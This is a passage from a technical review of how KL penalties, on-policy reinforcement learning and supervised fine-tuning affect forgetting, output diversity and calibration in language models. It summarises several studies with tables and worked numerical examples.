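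Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not satisfy the theorem's assumption about which policies a model can represent. The proof also requires the second step to be complete or nearly so, whereas ordinary training takes only a few gradient steps before it samples again. This can change which correct answers the model keeps. For example, suppose a policy has one adjustable score per response and gives two correct responses probabilities of 40% and 20%, and a wrong one 40%. The gradient on a correct response's score is its probability times the failure rate, so it is 0.16 for the common answer and 0.08 for the rare one. Training therefore raises the odds of the common answer over the rare one, although the closest correct policy would keep them at 2 to 1. In the random-number experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, most runs likewise settled on the number that the starting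 model preferred.

The theorem also assumes a reward of 0 or 1, which stops changing the policy once every response is correct. A reward model's score can keep rising as the policy moves away from the starting model. That may be why InstructGPT's PPO models lost so much reading comprehension even though they, too, learned from their own samples.

### Closeness with and without a penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in all their language-model runs. They used a penalty only on one group of small networks, at β = 0.1. Their results therefore support staying close in KL, but don't show that a penalty is needed to do so. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrongly say in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that Shenfeld and colleagues credit part of the benefit to GRPO's KL term.

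Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the penalty separately. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU questions or Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. They then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, along with mathematics and safety. Supervised fine-tuning on Countdown raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's Countdown score by 25.5 points but lowered its average score on the other tests by 36.4 points. GRPO raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points without lowering that average.

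GRPO had much the same balance of gains and losses without the KL penalty (β = 0) as with it (β = 0.05), except when Llama models trained on instruction following. Training on instruction following also caused the 8-billion-parameter Llama's largest loss under GRPO, 3.4 points even with the penalty. Chen and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not compare each response with others to the same prompt. It learned less than GRPO but forgot little on most tasks. They conclude that on-policy data is the main reason reinforcement learning forgets less.

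Luo and colleagues ran a harder test, training vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on five tasks in a row: medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. With unpenalised GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on each task immediately after training on it averaged 59.3%, but its average over all five had fallen to 48.5% by the end. With a KL penalty on the current task's prompts, the figures were 58.7% and 52.2%. The penalty helped this model keep what it had learned, but it reduced learning at each of three model sizes and did not consistently improve the final score.

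A KL penalty protects capabilities unevenly in supervised fine-tuning too. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained models on synthetic news articles containing new facts, with and without a penalty at β = 0.1. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the score on hard mathematics fell from 37.2 to 23.9 without the penalty and only to 36.2 with it, but the penalised model also learned fewer of the new facts (37.4% against 44.6%). For the 7-billion-parameter version, the mathematics score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without the penalty and to 27.6 with it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama followed instructions slightly worse with the penalty than without it.

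Penalising KL may do little to prevent forgetting, even if KL predicts forgetting well. On-policy training on verifiable tasks already keeps the KL small, so a penalty can't reduce it much further. The penalty also applies to KL on the new task's prompts, and training may lower that KL without undoing the changes that harm other skills.

### On-policy data or small KL?

If small KL is what protects old skills, it should also separate mild from severe forgetting among supervised runs. Chen and colleagues checked this for their two smallest models, estimating the forward KL from 100 test examples of the new task. In the table, "SFT" means training on answers from a larger Llama model, and "Self-SFT" means training on correct answers that the starting model itself wrote. Each cell gives the KL, then the average loss on other tasks in percentage points:

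| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

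In every row, GRPO had by far the smallest KL and forgot the least. But in four of the six rows, the supervised method with the larger KL forgot less than the other supervised method. The correlation between KL and forgetting across all the runs was 0.52, but KL values are on very different scales for different tasks, so comparisons within a row are fairer. In those comparisons, KL separates reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning but does not reliably rank the two supervised methods.

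Self-SFT led to far more forgetting than reinforcement learning in the language models, which is surprising after the oracle experiment. Correct answers from the starting model are samples from its closest always-correct distribution, and in ParityMNIST, training on labels from that distribution led to less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The language models probably memorised their small sample of answers. Chen and colleagues drew at most five answers per prompt and trained on them twice, so the model could learn those particular sentences rather than the distribution they came from. A parity label has only ten possible values, so there is much less to memorise. Training on data close to the starting model therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to it.

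When Chen and colleagues generated new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the training data and trained on the correct ones, Qwen models matched or beat the new-task accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning with little or no forgetting. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of training on fresh samples without sampling at every step.

Chen and colleagues used a simulation to illustrate one way on-policy learning could protect old skills. They represented the target policy as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the trained policy had only one curve, it had to move away from the old position to reach the new one, and on-policy learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised learning. With a second curve available, on-policy learning shifted that curve and left the old one almost intact, while supervised learning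 took probability from the old curve. On-policy learning also caused forgetting when the new task was much further away. The simulation shows that the explanation is possible, but real models may not keep old and new skills so separate.

### Same distance, different losses

When Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned their safety-trained models on GSM8K, safety and helpfulness both fell as the per-token KL grew, but larger models kept more of both at the same KL. Shenfeld and colleagues found no such benefit from size when they repeated supervised fine-tuning on chemistry with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better scores but faced the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. The two results are compatible because the first compares losses at equal KL and the second at equal new-task accuracy. The largest model in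 either study has 32 billion parameters, so neither shows what happens in the biggest models.

The starting policy matters as well as the distance. Sabbaghi and colleagues' own training method, FRPO, replaces the average reward with

−λ · ln E[ exp(−r/λ) ]

which gives extra weight to low-reward responses. At λ = 0.2, a policy that always earns 0.5 scores 0.5, while one that earns 0 or 1 equally often scores only 0.14. The second policy is more fragile, because later training can lower its average reward just by making its bad responses more common. Across 48 ways of fine-tuning Mistral, models first trained with FRPO kept more of their safety score than models first trained with GRPO, even at similar KL. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on mathematics and then fine-tuned them on code. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 73.0% to 42.3% after GRPO, but only to 64.5% after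 the best version of FRPO, with almost equal coding scores.

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the KL relationship directly in their fact-learning experiments and could not reproduce it consistently. These are the correlations between per-token KL on the training documents and forgetting, so a positive number means that more distant models forgot more:

| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
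|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Synthetic news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Synthetic news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation uses only six data points, and fine-tuning on the biomedical documents generally caused less forgetting, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence that a larger KL distance protects skills, but they do show that KL did not reliably predict forgetting in this setting.

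The same researchers found that a skill's improvement in post-training was a better predictor of how much it would decline in later fine-tuning. Instruction following, mathematics and coding had improved most, and they declined most. The correlation between gain and loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three of the four models, and 0.56 for the fourth. Fine-tuning on documents seems to move a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. A single KL figure cannot show this, because it measures how far the model has moved but not in which direction.

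Luo and colleagues argue that the relevant KL is the one on old tasks. They derive a Pinsker-type bound on forgetting that uses KL averaged over the old task's prompts and the old policy's responses. KL on a new task can stand in for this only if the tasks are similar, and measuring it directly requires the old data. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization, instead marks the weights that moved most during each task and penalises later changes to them. In the five-task test, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a final accuracy of 67.3% with this method, compared with 55.9% using the same reinforcement-learning algorithm alone. The method also kept the KL on old tasks much lower. Protecting an equal number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%. So constraining weights can still reduce forgetting, even though total weight change predicted forgetting poorly in the ParityMNIST table,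 because which weights change matters more than how much they change in total.

### Does the link extend to calibration and diversity?

None of these studies measured calibration or output diversity, and a model can lose either without losing accuracy. Suppose fine-tuning doubles the log-odds of every answer to a set of two-option questions. An answer the model gave 70% now gets 84%, so if the model was well calibrated before, it is now overconfident by 14 percentage points on such questions. It still picks the same answers, so its accuracy doesn't change, and the forward KL on such a question is only 0.07 nats. A plot of forgetting against KL would show this model very close to the original.

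Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning preserves more than benchmark accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues gave random Wikipedia paragraphs to models before and after training and compared which paragraphs the models represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns of similarity, models scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning to a similar accuracy. If the representations barely change on unrelated text, the probabilities there may not change much either, although a model can become more confident by scaling up its final scores without necessarily altering these similarities.

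Whether a small KL predicts that a model keeps its diversity depends on the prompts. On unrelated prompts, no reward favours one answer over another, so a policy that has moved little should keep most of its variety. On the new task, reinforcement learning can still narrow the policy to one of several correct answers while adding little to the KL. Researchers could check both cases without new training by sampling repeatedly from models whose KL they have already measured.

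## Does a stronger KL penalty keep outputs diverse?

In theory, a large enough β makes the policy match its reference model, including the variety of its outputs. Experiments that vary β give mixed evidence that this happens in training. In the best-known one, outputs were less varied under a stronger penalty. In two others, a stronger penalty preserved variety and somewhat reduced reward, though one of those used a different training method and the forward KL.

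### Measuring variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons, and then ran PPO with a KL coefficient of β = 0.05 and the SFT model as the reference. They measured diversity per input by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and diversity across inputs by comparing one summary from each post.

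They scored each set of summaries for wording, meaning and logical agreement. The measure of wording, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), counts the different runs of one to five consecutive tokens. For each length of run, it divides that count by the number one would expect from random draws:

EAD = distinct runs / ( V · [ 1 − (1 − 1/V)^C ] )

where V is the size of the vocabulary and C is the total number of runs. The adjustment is needed because longer texts repeat themselves more, however varied they are. With a toy vocabulary of ten words, a random text of 10 words contains 6.5 different ones on average, while a random text of 20 words contains only 8.8.

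They measured diversity of meaning with Sentence-BERT, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of outputs. They measured logical agreement with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. More contradictions and fewer implications give a higher NLI score.

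These scores can change independently. "My boss fired me for lateness" and "I lost my job because I kept turning up after nine" share almost no words but mean nearly the same thing. "My boss fired me" and "My boss promoted me" differ by only one word and contradict each other.

At β = 0.05, the RLHF model's summaries of a given post varied far less than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning, though the NLI score hardly changed. RLHF also reduced variety across posts, but much less. Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 on the SFT model with the same reward model. Those summaries varied across posts about as much as the SFT model's, or more, in wording and meaning, so the reward model alone cannot explain the loss under RLHF.

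GPT-4 also judged the RLHF summaries better than the SFT model's, both on Reddit posts and on news articles that training had not covered. The pattern in diversity was the same across the range of sizes of OPT, another family of pretrained models. In early tests on general instructions, however, the researchers found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect that their measures are suited to short outputs. RLHF had made the answers longer, which distorts most such measures.

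### Less variety at higher β

The KL penalty pulls the policy towards the SFT model, which has more varied outputs, so Kirk and colleagues tried to recover diversity by changing the penalty's strength. They trained summarisation models at β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Higher values reduced diversity per input and generally made the summaries worse.

This is surprising because a large β should heavily penalize a loss of variety. Summaries in this dataset are about 35 tokens long. If the SFT model gives each token of some summary a typical probability of 0.5, a policy that always writes that summary is 35 · ln 2, or 24 nats, from the reference. The penalty is then 0.24 units of reward at β = 0.01 and 24 units at β = 1.0. A policy identical to the SFT model has no penalty, so at β = 1.0 a badly narrowed policy should do much worse on the training objective than one that had learned nothing.

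The sweep's results include win rates and diversity for each β, but not the KL distance each run reached. If the high-β policies were closer to the SFT model and still less varied, the sweep would be direct evidence that closeness in KL does not preserve diversity. If they were at least as far from it as the other policies, the sweep would show only that PPO works poorly with a large β.

### Possible explanations

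Kirk and colleagues do not explain the reversal, and the explanations below are conjectures.

One possibility is that the ideal policy itself becomes less varied as β rises over part of the range. The theory says that its diversity returns to the reference's at very large β, but not that it rises steadily on the way. Here is an imaginary post with one stock summary, a thousand ordinary ones and a hundred excellent ones:

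| Summaries | Reward | Reference | Ideal, β = 10 | Ideal, β = 1 | Ideal, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stock summary | 3 | 20% | 25% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 ordinary ones, together | 0 | 79% | 73% | 15% | almost 0 |
| 100 excellent ones, together | 4 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 99.9% |
| Share of pairs that differ | | 96% | 94% | 44% | 99% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 more than halves the diversity in this example. The weaker penalty lets the policy move to the many excellent summaries that the reference model rarely produces, while the stronger one keeps it near a stock summary that the reference model already produces often. But this result depends on a large group of excellent summaries having almost equal rewards, and a learned reward model would rarely score a hundred summaries so evenly.

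Incomplete training does not easily explain the lower diversity. The runs lasted 750 steps of 256 summaries each, about 192,000 in all, which may be too few to reach the best policy. But the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, with all of its diversity, and a short run under a strong penalty should keep it close to that model. Stopping early should therefore, by itself, leave the outputs more diverse.

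The frozen layers are a weak explanation for the same reason. Kirk and colleagues trained only the last fifth of the model's layers to save computation. This limits what the policy can learn, but it can't prevent the policy from staying as it was before training.

Chance is harder to rule out, because the error bars in the sweep show how much diversity varies between posts, not how much it would vary if the researchers repeated the training. However, Kirk and colleagues report that their RLHF runs with OPT differed little between random seeds, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

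The most promising explanation is noise in PPO's estimates of the penalty, because this noise grows in proportion to β. It may also have hampered the InstructGPT sweep. The researchers rescaled the advantages, which are PPO's estimates of how much better each choice was than expected, to a standard size, and this could make the problem worse. When the penalty outweighs the reward, the updates stay just as large but mostly follow fluctuations in the penalty.

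The sweep also used one network both to write summaries and to predict future reward, whereas earlier work on the same dataset had used two. At high β, the network must mostly predict penalties, and each correction to those predictions changes the same layers that write the summaries. This could damage both quality and variety, which would match the sweep's results, but nobody appears to have tested it. Repeating the sweep with separate networks and several seeds, and recording the KL, would help to separate these explanations.

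### A penalty that kept completions varied

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, avoided PPO altogether. Their method samples a batch of completions, typically 16, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and takes one step of supervised training on it before sampling again. The loss is

KL(filtered ‖ π) + β · KL(ρ ‖ π)

where "filtered" is the distribution of the chosen completions, π is the policy and ρ is the starting model.

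Researchers fine-tuned the pretrained LLaMA 7B twice, changing only the KL coefficient β. At β = 0, the model reached the highest reward, but its completions became very similar. At β = 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the similarity between completions stayed almost the same as in the original model. Typical signs of collapse in their experiments were apologies attached to a refusal, irrelevant platitudes at the end of every answer, and false claims to work in technical support at a large company.

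The penalty here is the forward KL, which probably explains much of the success. For a fixed set of filtered completions, the policy that minimises the loss is a simple mixture:

π = (filtered + β · ρ) / (1 + β)

At β = 0.35, 74% of this mixture comes from the filtered completions and 26% from the original model. A response therefore keeps at least 26% of its probability under the original model, however low its reward. The usual reverse-KL penalty doesn't guarantee a minimum like this.

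A drawback of the floor is that it also protects bad responses. Real training takes small steps with a limited model, so it only approximates the mixture.

Mukobi and colleagues measured diversity more loosely than Kirk and colleagues did. They compared pairs of completions using METEOR, a score designed to measure how closely a machine translation matches a human one. The completions in each pair answered prompts from the same dataset, but the researchers do not say whether they answered the same prompt. The result is therefore better evidence about how much the model repeats stock phrases across prompts than about how much its answers to one prompt vary.

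The experiments also varied the KL coefficient β from 0 to 0.5, with five random seeds, starting from either the pretrained model or a version fine-tuned on about 12,000 instructions with example answers. A wider range of coefficients gave both high reward and varied completions when training started from the fine-tuned version. Supervised fine-tuning thus made β easier to choose, although it can also remove some of the diversity that the penalty is supposed to protect.

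### A small increase in the usual penalty

A test with PPO and the usual reverse KL also contradicts the trend that Kirk and colleagues found. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) raised β from 0.05 to 0.075 for Gemma-2B, a small Google model. Output diversity rose and reward fell, as the theory predicts.

A rough calculation suggests why such a small change could matter. On the Reddit summaries, ordinary RLHF at β = 0.05 raised this model's reward by 1.42 units. If always writing the same 35-token summary gives the policy a KL divergence of 24 nats from the reference, the penalty is 1.2 units at β = 0.05 and 1.8 at β = 0.075. A gain of 1.42 would exceed the first penalty but not the second. The figures depend on how predictable the SFT model's summaries are, but for short outputs a β of 0.05 can allow near-total collapse.

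The results of the two sweeps may be compatible. Kirk and colleagues tested no coefficients between 0.05 and 0.5, so diversity could rise just above 0.05 and fall again at much larger values. Sun and colleagues also used a separate network to predict rewards, which fits the conjecture that sharing one network caused problems at high β. But they compared only two coefficients on one model, too few to establish a trend.

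Their main results, shown in the table, give a further hint. They cover Reddit summaries, with ten samples for each post. The wording score is higher when summaries share fewer word sequences. The similarity score compares meanings, so a lower value means more diversity.

| Model | β | Wording: SFT | Wording: RLHF | Similarity: SFT | Similarity: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
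| Gemma 7B | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The model with the largest β lost the least diversity on both measures. Its wording score fell by 36%, compared with 47% to 67% for the others. Since the models also differ in size, training data and learning rate, the larger penalty may not be the reason for the smaller loss.

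On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, diversity of wording and diversity of meaning sometimes moved in opposite directions. After RLHF, Gemma 7B's answers were more varied in wording (the score rose from 0.21 to 0.23) but more similar in meaning (similarity rose from 0.64 to 0.73), so a measure of wording alone would have shown an increase in diversity.

### Rewarding novelty

Sun and colleagues then kept β unchanged and added a bonus for unfamiliar text. A small extra network takes the model's internal state and the next token, and predicts the state that follows. The larger its error, the larger the bonus. The network keeps learning, so phrases the model uses often become predictable and bring only a small bonus. The model receives the bonus only when it picks a token other than the one it rates most likely, which happened for about 20% of tokens.

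The bonus recovered some of the lost diversity in the Reddit summaries without lowering the reward for any of the four models. It recovered about half of the lost diversity in wording for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, just over a third for Gemma 2B and the smaller Llama, and 8% for Gemma 7B. It recovered between 6% and 18% of the lost diversity in meaning. The bonus therefore mainly changed how the summaries were phrased, and all four models remained less varied than their SFT models.

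A competing method rewards outputs directly for differing from one another. It came from work on red-teaming, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. For Gemma 7B, the method restored slightly more variety of wording than the curiosity bonus did, but it made the outputs more alike in meaning than ordinary RLHF had and lowered the reward from 2.02 to 1.87.

Both methods raised some measure of diversity without changing β. The curiosity bonus did so without lowering reward, so ordinary RLHF removed at least some variety that it could have kept at the same reward. Raising β to restore such variety would also undo some of the changes that improved the summaries, a drawback that Soft Preference Learning is designed to avoid.

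### Diversity lost before reinforcement learning

All these comparisons start from the SFT model, which may already have lost variety that the penalty cannot restore. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes earlier work showing that an SFT model with near-certain outputs can lead to further collapse during preference training.

Once the reference model is narrow, the KL penalty discourages widening the policy again. If the reference is split evenly between two good answers, narrowing the policy to 99% and 1% adds 0.64 nats of reverse KL, the usual penalty. If the reference is already at 99% and 1%, restoring an even split adds 1.61 nats, about two and a half times as much.

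Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much diversity each stage removes. They used Olmo 3, a family of models for which the developers released the intermediate versions. All versions have 7 billion parameters and descend from one pretrained model, but they follow three paths:

- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised data consists of about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
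- Instruct models answer directly. They start from the Think SFT model and receive about 2.2 million further examples from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero models go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

The researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, removed any written reasoning, and compared the meanings of the final answers using Sentence-BERT. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity:

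| Path | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On the Think path, supervised fine-tuning removed about as much diversity as the whole procedure did, so even a perfect penalty in the later stages could have protected only the remaining 38%. On the Instruct path, training on broader data restored a median of 40% of the diversity that the Think SFT model had lost, but DPO then removed much of what was restored. Losses also varied widely around the average from task to task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the pretrained model's diversity.

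These results help reconcile studies that trace lost diversity to different training stages. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) traces losses in creative tasks to the reward step. Other researchers attributed narrower stories to DPO and narrower reasoning to supervised fine-tuning. Each could be right about the models they studied, because a stage can remove only the diversity that earlier stages have left.

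Output diversity depends on the training data as well as the stage. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tests whether supervised fine-tuning inherently narrows outputs. It compares how often two samples from a model match with how often two samples from the target data match. In one of its tests, more fine-tuning data brought the match rate closer to the target's for all four models, at least among outputs the researchers could parse. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore increase diversity if the examples are more varied than the model's outputs, but two related teacher models provide a narrow target to imitate.

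Preference data can narrow outputs too. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data rather than the pretraining corpus. It also cites an argument that human raters systematically prefer familiar text. If so, familiar stories get higher rewards, which pushes the policy towards writing them even under a KL penalty.

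### Does removing the penalty preserve diversity?

The reinforcement learning in all three Olmo paths used no KL penalty. Since RL-Zero kept 93% of the pretrained model's diversity, Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty may help keep final diversity higher. They also suggest that the Think models regained a little diversity because, without a penalty, they could return to answers that earlier training stages had suppressed.

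The second suggestion is plausible, because a penalty would have measured distance from an already narrow model. But the experiment had no matching run with a penalty, so it can't show that removing the penalty helped. RL-Zero also skipped the two stages that caused most of the loss of diversity in the other models.

The RL-Zero models had also learned much less. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think, so some were no better than the model they started from. A policy that has improved so little may still produce diverse outputs simply because training has hardly changed it. A fairer test would compare penalised and unpenalised runs at the same accuracy.

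Even without a KL penalty, diversity depended somewhat on the type of reward. RL-Zero models trained to follow precise instructions kept 99% of the original diversity on average, while those trained to write code that passes tests kept 88%. The code reward's narrower definition of success could explain this gap, but the models may also have moved different distances from the pretrained model.

### Different words for the same content

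The Olmo results are relevant to the view that the penalty mainly protects fluency, because they show that fluent text can lose much of its diversity of meaning. Average diversity of meaning fell from 0.32 in the pretrained model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model, while variety of wording stayed the same or increased. On a story-writing task, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

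Karouzos and colleagues also estimated the number of effectively different outputs among the 16 samples using the Vendi score, which is 1 if all outputs are identical in meaning and 16 if they are all completely different. For stories, the score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A model acting as judge still preferred these stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

The Think models also lost 78% of their diversity of meaning on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and other topics on which people legitimately disagree. Their answers still contradicted one another fairly often, which could reflect different opinions or simple inconsistency. The measures can't distinguish the two or identify which opinions have disappeared.

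All models in this comparison sampled at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the pretrained model. A lower temperature makes outputs less varied, so these figures may understate the pretrained model's usual diversity and therefore the loss of diversity.

### Counting only good outputs

A pretrained model's outputs may differ partly because many of them are wrong or unusable. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), by Shypula and colleagues, counts diversity only among outputs of adequate quality. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the paper, preference-tuned models keep more diversity than other models by this measure.

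Suppose a pretrained model writes 16 stories with different plots, of which 4 are readable, and a tuned model writes 16 readable stories with 6 different plots. The pretrained model is more diverse by the usual measures. But a count of different good outputs favours the tuned model, which gives a reader looking for ideas 6 readable plots instead of 4. The average difference between good outputs is still larger for the pretrained model, because no two of its stories share a plot.

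Karouzos and colleagues measured the average fall in diversity on tasks with checkable answers and calculated how much of it remained when they compared only correct outputs. The rest came from removing errors.

| Task | Share of the fall that remained among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | under 10% |

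For programming, most of the apparent collapse in diversity came from the loss of incorrect programs. On the other tasks, correct outputs had also become more alike. The programming figures may understate the loss of diversity because they come from a general measure of meaning. The researchers also compared the structure of the Think model's correct HumanEval programs and found them very similar.

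Higher quality did not always mean a wider variety of good answers, either. On GSM8K, the pretrained model produced about 8.5 correct answers in 16, with a Vendi score of 1.7. The Think and Instruct models produced about 15 correct answers, but their Vendi scores across these tasks were mostly between 1.3 and 1.6. The pretrained model's correct answers were fewer but slightly more varied, so the argument of Shypula and colleagues does not extend to every task.

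Variety among correct solutions is useful when a user samples repeatedly and takes the most common answer. An RL-Zero model and a Think model with its written reasoning switched off each solved about 49% of algebra problems on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as varied, and voting among 16 samples raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

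If only good outputs count towards diversity, the high-β models of Kirk and colleagues look worse, since their summaries were generally both less varied and lower in quality. The unpenalised SuperHF model would also do badly, because its completions earned high rewards but were nearly interchangeable. For Gemma-2B at β = 0.075, the result depends on the quality threshold. If the threshold is low, most summaries would pass and the extra variety would count as a gain, but a high threshold could exclude more summaries than the stronger penalty had added, because reward also fell.

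## Does a model stay calibrated when trained under a KL penalty?

Language models are often overconfident after post-training, even when their accuracy doesn't drop. On multiple-choice questions, rescaling the model's scores by a single number removes much of the excess confidence. In some reasoning models, confidence also becomes a worse guide to which answers are right, and rescaling can't fix that. The studies behind these findings either compare models before and after training or train without a KL penalty. None changes only the penalty's weight, β, so they don't show how much calibration the penalty preserves.

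### Calibration before and after RLHF

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the options A to D on a subset of MMLU against how often those options were right. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, so an option with a probability of 70% was right about 70% of the time. After post-training, the model was much less calibrated on the same questions.

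The pretrained and RLHF versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI used, so the loss of calibration did not come with a similar loss of accuracy.

These results don't show what the KL penalty contributed. OpenAI published few details of its training method, so outsiders don't know the value of β or how far the model moved from its reference. Post-training also included rewards from GPT-4 classifiers that checked whether the model refused the right requests. Any of these steps could have changed the model's confidence.

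In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The larger pretrained models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt labelled the options with letters and the model answered with a letter. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". Calibration error therefore depends on the format of the test as well as on the model's training.

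Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after RLHF. These models looked miscalibrated at first, but a single temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several evaluations. The researchers had followed the training process of Anthropic's earlier helpful and harmless assistant, which used a β of only 0.001. If they kept that value, the penalty hardly restrained the policy, but the policy's confidence still retained most of its information.

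Few developers have published such comparisons since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OLMo 3. All nine reports give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none includes calibration results.

### Inflated confidence and lost ranking

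A temperature adjustment divides the model's scores for the possible answers by a number T before converting them to probabilities. This never changes which answer is most probable. On a two-option question, it divides the log-odds by T. With T = 2, odds of 81 to 1 become 9 to 1, so a confidence of 98.8% falls to 90%. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest calibration error on one set of questions, then apply it to others.

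Rescaling therefore works when the model is overconfident everywhere but still more confident where it is more often right. It fails when training has destroyed that ranking. The usual measure of the ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

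Here are three imaginary models that answer the same 200 two-option questions. Each gets 150 right.

| Model | First 100 answers | Other 100 answers | ECE | AUROC | Lowest ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% confident, 90 right | 60% confident, 60 right | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Inflated confidence | 98.8% confident, 90 right | 69.2% confident, 60 right | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0 |
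| Lost ranking | 98.8% confident, 75 right | 69.2% confident, 75 right | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A temperature of 2 turns the second model back into the first. The best temperature for the third model is 4, which lowers its confidences to 75% and 55%. The model is then 20 points underconfident on the second group, and its confidence still doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

Neither ECE nor AUROC is enough alone. A model that reported 75% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of zero here, but its confidence wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model that raises all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC, however misleading they become.

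### What the penalised objective does to confidence

The formula for the ideal policy suggests when each kind of loss should occur. Suppose a calibrated reference model gives its preferred option a probability of p on a two-option question, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As far as the model can tell, the preferred option earns p on average and the other earns 1 − p. The ideal policy's log-odds for the preferred option are then

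ln( p / (1 − p) ) + (2p − 1) / β

The first term comes from the reference and the second from the reward. The table shows the resulting confidence, with and without a temperature adjustment:

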